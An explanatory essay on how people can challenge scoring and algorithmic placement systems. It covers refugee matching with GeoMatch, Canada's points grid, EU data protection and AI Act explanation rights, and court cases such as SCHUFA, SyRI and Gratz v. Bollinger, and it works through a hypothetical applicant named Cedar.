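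Other programmes have fewer results to report. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, the American agency Global Refuge began using GeoMatch in April 2023. The first version saved staff time and spread arrivals more evenly. Employment recommendations and an evaluation were to follow. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoMatch/MisMatch* that GeoMatch has been in a trial phase in the Netherlands since 2025.

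A live trial can also test for effects on the goods left out, if researchers ask both groups whether they see relatives, speak their language with neighbours or have made friends. Small effects would be hard to detect, because even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference in a yes-or-no answer is about 4 percentage points. The social side effect of the employment target was about 4 points in the first German study and half a point in the second, so a trial the size of Switzerland's might just detect the larger effect but would almost certainly miss the smaller one.

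## Giving affected people a way to challenge the weights

A rule that raises average employment can still treat one household wrongly. Suppose the agency uses equal weights, so Birch gets the place with 56.7 points and Cedar comes second with 53.3. Cedar wants to challenge the decision and could object on any of five grounds.

The agency may have a fact wrong. If it overlooked a job offer at 32,000 euros and predicted earnings of 26,000, Cedar's economy score should be 40 instead of 20, which raises the total to 60 and wins the place. An officer may have misapplied a rule, say by ignoring a sister although the rules count siblings. Cedar may think the culture score uses a poor proxy, because it counts speakers of Cedar's language and ignores the choir that Cedar wants to join. Cedar may object to the weights, which make a point of family life worth only 300 euros a year. Or Cedar may object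 to being scored at all, perhaps because the relatives are young children and living with them is a right.

| What the person disputes | Who can usually raise it | Where | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | The applicant | The agency, then a court or tribunal | A corrected score |
| A misapplied rule | The applicant | The agency, then a court or tribunal | A fresh decision |
| A poor proxy | Applicants, researchers or auditors who can get the data | Regulators and the agency's own reviews | A better measure, usually for later applicants |
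| The weights | Almost anyone, but mainly organisations | Consultations and parliament; courts if the weights are unlawful | New weights, usually for later applicants |
| The use of a score | People whose rights are at stake, and organisations | Parliament and courts that apply constitutional or human rights | A different procedure |

Most appeal systems deal only with wrong facts and misapplied rules, which a reviewer can settle by comparing the file with the rules. But someone who thinks the agency undervalues family life is usually disputing the proxy used to measure it, the weights or the use of a score, which these appeals don't cover.

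The European Union's relocation scheme, which gives applicants no right to choose a country, has an appeal of this narrow kind. According to EUAA, a court hearing an appeal against a transfer may consider only a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment, decisive new circumstances and, in some cases, errors in applying the family criteria. An applicant therefore cannot argue that a cousin in Prague should have counted for more than a year of study in Madrid. The procedure is otherwise fairly generous, since the transfer stops until the court has ruled on the first request to suspend it, and applicants who cannot afford a lawyer can usually get one free.

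### Judicial review in Canada

Candidates whom Canada invites to apply still have to prove the facts behind their points. If an officer disallows a year of work experience and refuses the application, the candidate can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. Under section 72 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, the candidate needs the court's permission and has 15 days to apply if the matter arose in Canada, or 60 days if it arose abroad.

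Since the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* decision of 2019, the judges usually ask whether the officer's decision was reasonable, given the evidence, the law and the officer's reasons. They do not normally recount the points. If the decision was unreasonable, they generally send the case back for another officer to decide. A candidate who never gets an invitation is in a weaker position, because the profile expires after a year without a refusal for the judges to review.

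Canadian courts are much more reluctant to review the numbers in a formula. In *Auer v. Auer* (2024), a father challenged the guidelines behind the country's child-support tables, arguing that they made the paying parent bear too much of the cost. The Supreme Court upheld the guidelines. Parliament had required them to reflect both parents' duty to support their children according to their means, and had given the cabinet wide discretion over how. The judges asked whether the guidelines fell within that authority and declined to judge whether they were good policy.

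A challenge to the 15 sibling points would probably fail for the same reason. The immigration act leaves the basis for ranking to the minister, so a court could accept 15 points or 40. It might intervene if the minister gave points for something unrelated to the act's purposes, or in a way that discriminated unlawfully.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, adds some protection. Federal departments must assess an automated system's likely impact before using it and publish the result. They must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge those decisions. The directive covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, but only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and Express Entry dates from 2015. It is also a policy rather than a statute, so applicants would find it hard to enforce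 in court. And a department can tell people how to challenge a decision without giving them any way to challenge the weights behind it.

### When a court struck down a weight

Judges sometimes rule on the size of a weight. The University of Michigan used to score applicants to its main undergraduate college out of 150 points, and 100 normally secured a place. Applicants from under-represented racial minorities got 20 points, Michigan residents got 10, and applicants with outstanding artistic talent got at most 5 for it.

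In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the 20 points violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected partly to the size of the bonus, which was a fifth of what an applicant needed for admission and so decided the outcome for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. He also objected that the university awarded it automatically, without considering what each person would contribute. He noted that even an artist as gifted as Picasso could earn no more than 5 points for talent.

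The challengers could attack the weight because it depended on race, which triggers strict scrutiny under the constitution. A rejected applicant who painted would have had no such basis for asking the same judges to raise the 5 points for art.

On the same day, the court upheld admissions at the university's law school, which also considered race but assigned it no fixed number of points. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Gratz*, objected that this rewarded universities for hiding what they were doing. The court largely ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, but Souter's concern applies to other scoring systems, because agencies have a reason to keep their weights vague if judges strike down only explicit ones.

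Britain's Highly Skilled Migrant Programme admitted people who scored well on a points test and let them extend their stay if they were working or looking for suitable work. In November 2006 the government introduced a stricter points test for extensions and applied it to people who had already moved. HSMP Forum, an organisation set up by affected migrants, won a High Court case against the government in 2008. The judge held that people had joined on the original terms, often after giving up homes and careers, and that changing those terms for them would cause "conspicuous unfairness".

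That reasoning would be harder to use against Canada's change of November 2026. Candidates in the Express Entry pool had not yet been given a place, and Canadian courts protect legitimate expectations about procedure, such as a promised consultation, but not about the outcome. The British ruling protected people who had relied on the old weights, but it left the government free to apply the stricter test to newcomers, and the court did not decide which weights were better.

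### Credit scores and European data protection law

In the European Union, data protection law helps people find out how a score works. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

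Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores make these rights more useful. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The company told her the score and roughly how its method worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

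In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would have no duty to. The same argument may apply when government officials nearly always follow a score that someone else produced.

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that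 claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

These rights mainly help people discover wrong facts, misapplied rules and poor proxies. The Austrian customer could learn how a different address or income would have affected the result, but had no right to learn the effect of different weights. A person who successfully objects to a fully automated decision may get a human reviewer who applies the same weights.

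### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

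An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. It is not obvious whether this also delays the right in Article 86. That article is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's proposal for the delay included the rules that classify systems as well as the duties. If the classification rules are also delayed, Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

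Even after 2027, the right will not cover every scoring system. The act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which probably describes a points grid. GeoMatch learns from data, so it is an AI system, but the act's high-risk list for migration does not clearly include a tool that chooses a region for someone who already has asylum. The list mentions tools for assessing risks, examining whether people are eligible for asylum, visas or residence permits, and identifying people.

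### GeoMatch in the Netherlands

The Dutch trial of GeoMatch illustrates these gaps. The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) places recognised refugees in one of 35 labour market regions. Alajak and colleagues worked with journalists from Follow the Money to obtain 35 documents about the tool through freedom of information requests between 2023 and 2025. COA did not decide one request, dated 20 November 2023, until 13 August 2024.

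The researchers used close reading, a method from literary studies, to examine how the documents framed the project and what they left out. They focused on COA's project plan, the developers' 104-page technical documentation and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte.

Before GeoMatch, a COA employee interviewed each refugee and recorded "hard" criteria, such as job prospects, close family and medical advice, and "soft" ones, such as more distant relatives or ties to a region. The same staff then drafted a recommendation. Now, staff receive three suggestions from GeoMatch after the interview and can then add up to three regions of their own. A separate decision-maker picks one region from the combined list.

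The technical documentation contains a chart for each region that ranks the traits by their influence on the predictions. COA and the developers agreed not to give staff these charts, reasoning that staff who focused on single cases would get "an incomplete picture" of the tool's purpose. Staff had no clear instructions for explaining the software to refugees. Refugees had only a short statement on COA's website and no direct say in the final choice. Alajak and colleagues conclude that both refugees and staff have become less able to contest a placement.

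The researchers' evidence is strong on what the procedure allows but weaker on what happens in interviews, because, as they acknowledge, they did not speak to refugees or caseworkers. Staff can still put a region on the list because a refugee's brother lives there. *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, an account by the researchers' university, Utrecht, quotes two of them as saying that human oversight "is eliminated altogether". That goes further than their article, which describes a procedure in which a person makes the final choice.

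The older process was not very open to challenge either. Mohamed and Smith (2024), in *Ethically informed algorithmic matching and refugee resettlement*, point out that organisations placing refugees by hand rarely keep verifiable records of their reasons. Both work for Pairity, which designed the matching for Re:Match, so they have an interest in the comparison. But a refugee who asked a Dutch caseworker in 2019 why they were going to Twente may not have received much of an answer. However, the caseworker who heard the objection could change the recommendation, whereas now someone else decides.

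### Proxies that refugees could not see

The Dutch documents also contain proxies that someone might dispute. GeoMatch counts a placement as a success if anyone in the family does even a single day of paid work in the first year after moving into housing. It uses data only from people who stayed in their first region, although about a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands move. A region that many people left because they could not find work may therefore look better than it was.

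Alajak and colleagues also argue that GeoMatch hardly matches people by skill. Age, country of origin, language and marital status rank high in the charts, while work experience ranks low. Even around Eindhoven, a centre of the technology industry, experience in IT had less than a fifth of the influence of a trait like age. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with the Canadian earnings predictors, a rare trait can rank low and still greatly change the predictions for those who have it. A chart of average influence cannot show an experienced programmer how much that experience changed their own prediction.

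The charge of discrimination has better support. An outside risk assessment warned that country of birth and language can act as proxies for ethnicity or religion. A footnote in the developers' documentation estimates the yearly saving to the government at 5.3 million euros, or 4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. A parliament could reasonably debate whether leaving them out is worth losing 800,000 euros a year, but the figure became public only through a freedom of information request. COA did not give the researchers the final list of predictors despite several requests, so outsiders cannot tell which of these traits the live tool uses.

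### What the developers say

The developers stress that people make the final decision. According to Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, placement officers can accept, change or ignore any recommendation, and their training covers what the tool leaves out. The team studies when officers override the tool, interviews refugees about their placements and checks whether particular groups lose out. Several audits, including an AI impact assessment, preceded the Dutch pilot. A data scientist at the Immigration Policy Lab says the aim was a tool that placement officers would "fully own".

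All these powers belong to officers, agencies or developers. A refugee who wants to use them has to persuade an officer. The officer then has to argue for another region without knowing why GeoMatch recommended its three regions.

The developers' best argument is that the tool raises employment. In the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues found that optimised recommendations raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3 per cent. After 36 months, the share of cases in which an adult had a job was 5.2 points higher. The gains did not seem to come at the expense of people with the poorest results, since employment was at least as high at almost every point of the distribution. Some individuals may still have done worse than they would have under the old system. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) proposes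 adjusting the predictions so that this happens to fewer people, though so far only simulations support the method.

The Swiss results are also relevant to the legal question. An optimised recommendation made a case about 88 percentage points more likely to go to the recommended canton, so officers seldom overrode it. They did not know which recommendations were optimised, and they might have known about education, occupation or language skills, on which the software had no data. If Dutch decision-makers follow GeoMatch as closely, refugees have a good argument under the SCHUFA ruling that the recommendation is itself the decision.

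That would matter because Dutch law permits some fully automated decisions but does not extend that permission to profiling, which includes predicting someone's chance of work from personal traits. The Dutch data protection authority gave similar advice in October 2024 on risk selection by the tax, benefits and customs services. According to Tweede Kamer (2025), a written answer to the lower house of parliament, the authority accepts automated selection without a specific legal basis if it only prompts officials to make enquiries and any consequences follow "meaningful human intervention". A list of three regions does more than prompt an enquiry.

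Dutch courts have also demanded more openness than COA has offered. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind software that calculated nitrogen pollution for farm and building permits. The court reasoned that people could not otherwise challenge the permits on equal terms. A refugee could make a similar argument about GeoMatch.

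### What Cedar should be told

A useful explanation allows Cedar to work out which kind of objection to make. With equal weights, the agency's letter could contain the following:

| Part of the explanation | For Cedar |
|---|---|
| Scores | Economy 20, culture 50, family 90 |
| Weights | One third each, so one family point counts as much as 300 euros of yearly earnings |
| Total and cut-off | 53.3; the place went to a household with 56.7 |
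| Facts that would have changed the result | Predicted earnings above 29,000 euros, or a culture score above 60 |
| Weights that would have changed the result | More than 36.4 per cent on family, with the rest split equally |

The last two rows give Cedar different information. Cedar already has 90 points for family, and even a perfect 100 would only have tied it with Birch. An explanation that covered only Cedar's own data, like the one the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores, would therefore imply that Cedar should earn more or find a bigger language community. The weights show that the result also depended on a close judgement about family, since Cedar would have won if the agency had valued a family point at more than about 343 euros instead of 300.

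The explanation would be less encouraging for Cedar if the agency had put 60 per cent on economy and 20 per cent on each of the others. Ash would then have won by 66 points to 40. With culture still at 20 per cent, Cedar would have won only if the weight on family had more than doubled, to about 42 per cent. Cedar might still think the weights unjust, but would know that a small correction would not change the result.

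Such a letter can reveal too much about the winner. Cedar knows Birch's total and the exact weight at which the result changes, and can use them to calculate that Birch scored 20 for family. If the agency says only that the result changes between 36 and 37 per cent, Birch's family score could be anything from 10 to 33. Disclosure matters less in a pool of thousands, where the candidate at the cut-off is anonymous. The agency would have to rank everyone again for each set of weights, because the cut-off moves too, but a computer can do that quickly.

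The letter should also include the name of whoever set the weights, their reasons, and the date when they will next review the weights. Without the name, Cedar would know what to object to but not where to send the objection.

### Rights to contest and systems people can contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to contest automated decisions individually, even if regulators also check the systems in advance. They compare ways of providing this right by whether the law sets precise steps and deadlines or a general standard such as "suitable safeguards", and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also specifies what entitles a person to win.

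The EU relocation appeal has precise steps and deadlines but few grounds on which an applicant can win, and more legal aid would not add any. An applicant who thinks the choice of country gave too little weight to a cousin needs a right to have officials properly consider that tie.

Individual rights are also of limited use in disputes about weights, because the same weights apply to everyone. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink, Ianus Keller and colleagues, therefore looks at the whole life of a system. It recommends five features: built-in safeguards, controls that let people adjust automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also recommends practices for developers, such as treating disagreement as useful during design and inviting outside oversight.

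COA's process has some of these features. Staff can add regions, and auditors have examined the software. But refugees have no clear way to request a review, and outsiders had to use freedom of information law to see how the process worked. Mohamed and Smith recommend letting refugees refuse a match and go through the ordinary process instead, where possible. Refugees would not have to show that the algorithm made a mistake, but refusing would help little if the ordinary process took another year.

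### Challenging the weights together

Organisations are often better able than individuals to challenge weights. They can compare hundreds of cases, pay for statistical advice and continue after an applicant has given up or moved. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, and member states may let such bodies act without being asked.

In 2020, Dutch civil rights groups and a trade union federation won a court case that stopped a scoring system called SyRI, which combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The ruling ended the use of SyRI, whereas correcting an individual file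 would have left the system in place. But the court based its decision on secrecy and privacy, so the ruling would not help much against a published points grid with the wrong weights.

In English school admissions, people can challenge the published criteria themselves. When a school has too many applicants, its admission rules determine who gets priority, for instance children who have a sibling at the school or live nearby. Anyone who thinks next year's rules are unfair or unlawful can object by 15 May to the Schools Adjudicator, an independent official whose decision binds the school. An immigration ministry could similarly have an independent body hear objections to the points before each year's rounds. The body's power to change the points would need limits, since elected politicians should probably decide how much family counts relative to earnings. But it could at least require the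 ministry to give reasons for the points and reconsider them.

A consultation, such as Canada's 2026 survey, is weaker than this because the ministry can ignore the answers. It is more useful when the agency must first publish tests of the weights that show who would have got a place in past rounds under each proposal, and how the results differ for women, families or people from different countries.

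Impact assessments can provide some of this information if they start early enough. The *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), a Dutch form for assessing how algorithms affect human rights, begins with the reasons for a system, its goals, the values involved and its legal basis. It then covers the data, followed by how people will use the results. This order helps because an agency that begins with the data may have chosen employment as the target before anyone asks whether it is the right one.

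Developers can also show how other choices would affect the results. The Immigration Policy Lab tested versions of its placement software that spread the gains more evenly between groups, such as people with different levels of education. On American and Dutch data, this lowered overall performance only slightly. Refugee organisations could use such findings to argue for a different version, if the agency publishes the findings before it chooses one.

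A fixed review of the weights every two or three years would let applicants plan and give organisations time to collect evidence. The agency could still act sooner against fraud or a clear error.

### Does disclosure invite gaming?

Agencies sometimes argue that people will exploit a score if they know how it works. Some responses are what the agency wants, such as learning French to earn points. Others are harmful, such as buying a fake job offer or listing a spouse as staying behind. Canada publishes its whole grid and has such problems, but secrecy would not necessarily prevent them. Consultants with many clients can work out roughly what a secret grid rewards, and applicants who cannot afford a consultant would be at a disadvantage.

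Publishing the weights while keeping fraud-detection methods confidential is usually better than hiding the weights. The agency can also shift points to facts it can verify. If people can gain from a false claim about family ties, for example, checking the claim will help more than hiding its weight.

The risk of gaming is a poor reason for secrecy about a tool like GeoMatch. Refugees cannot change their age or country of origin to get a better region. They might exaggerate their work experience, but that risk was not why COA withheld the charts from staff.

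### Fairness to the other applicants

If Cedar persuades the agency that family criteria should count for 40 per cent of the score, the agency cannot apply the new weight to Cedar alone. Birch applied under the old weights and won. Other households may have lost for the same reason as Cedar but not appealed, and some may not have applied because they thought they had no chance. Changing the weights only for those who appeal would favour people with lawyers and undermine the consistency that justified using a scoring system.

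This is a good reason to change weights only for later rounds, but it does not justify refusing to hear the complaint. Cedar's case may be the best evidence that the weights need changing, even if Cedar gets nothing from the change. An agency could partly make up for this by automatically entering unsuccessful applicants in the next round under the new weights.

The case is different when the agency gets facts wrong or misapplies its rules. It has then broken its own rules, and Cedar should get what it was entitled to under them. The agency can reserve a few places for successful appeals so that it does not have to take Birch's place away after the household has sold its furniture.

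In English school appeals, a panel can admit a child even if the school applied its admission rules correctly, except in the youngest classes, where a legal limit on class size applies. The panel weighs the family's reasons against the harm that one more pupil would do to the school. Other children keep their places, and the admission rules stay the same. This only works if the institution can admit a few more people than planned. A programme with a strict ceiling would have to reserve places for successful appeals, leaving fewer for other applicants.

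### People outside the country

Governments may also argue that people abroad have no standing to complain about how a country selects immigrants, but this is only partly true in law. Foreigners abroad can seek judicial review in Canada, which sets a 60-day deadline for matters that arise outside the country. When an organisation established in the EU handles people's data in the course of its work there, the GDPR protects those people wherever they live. American law gives people abroad much less recourse. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the US Supreme Court confirmed that courts generally do not review visa refusals by consular officers, even when the applicant is married to an American citizen.

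Letting people abroad vote on the weights is a separate and harder question than letting them point out a mistake. A ministry that invites applications, charges fees and publishes a scoring grid has told people how it will treat them. Someone in Manila who spent two years meeting the grid's criteria has a fair claim to an accurate score and an honest explanation, even if only Canadians should choose the weights.

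Applicants may have to rely on people inside the country to challenge the weights themselves. Cedar's relatives, a town that wants to keep its minority-language school, or an employer with vacancies can lobby a minister or respond to a consultation. Applicants with no relatives, community or employer in the country have nobody to do this for them. An agency can partly compensate by inviting comments from rejected applicants and publishing its replies, though most of those who comment will be people who still hope to get in.
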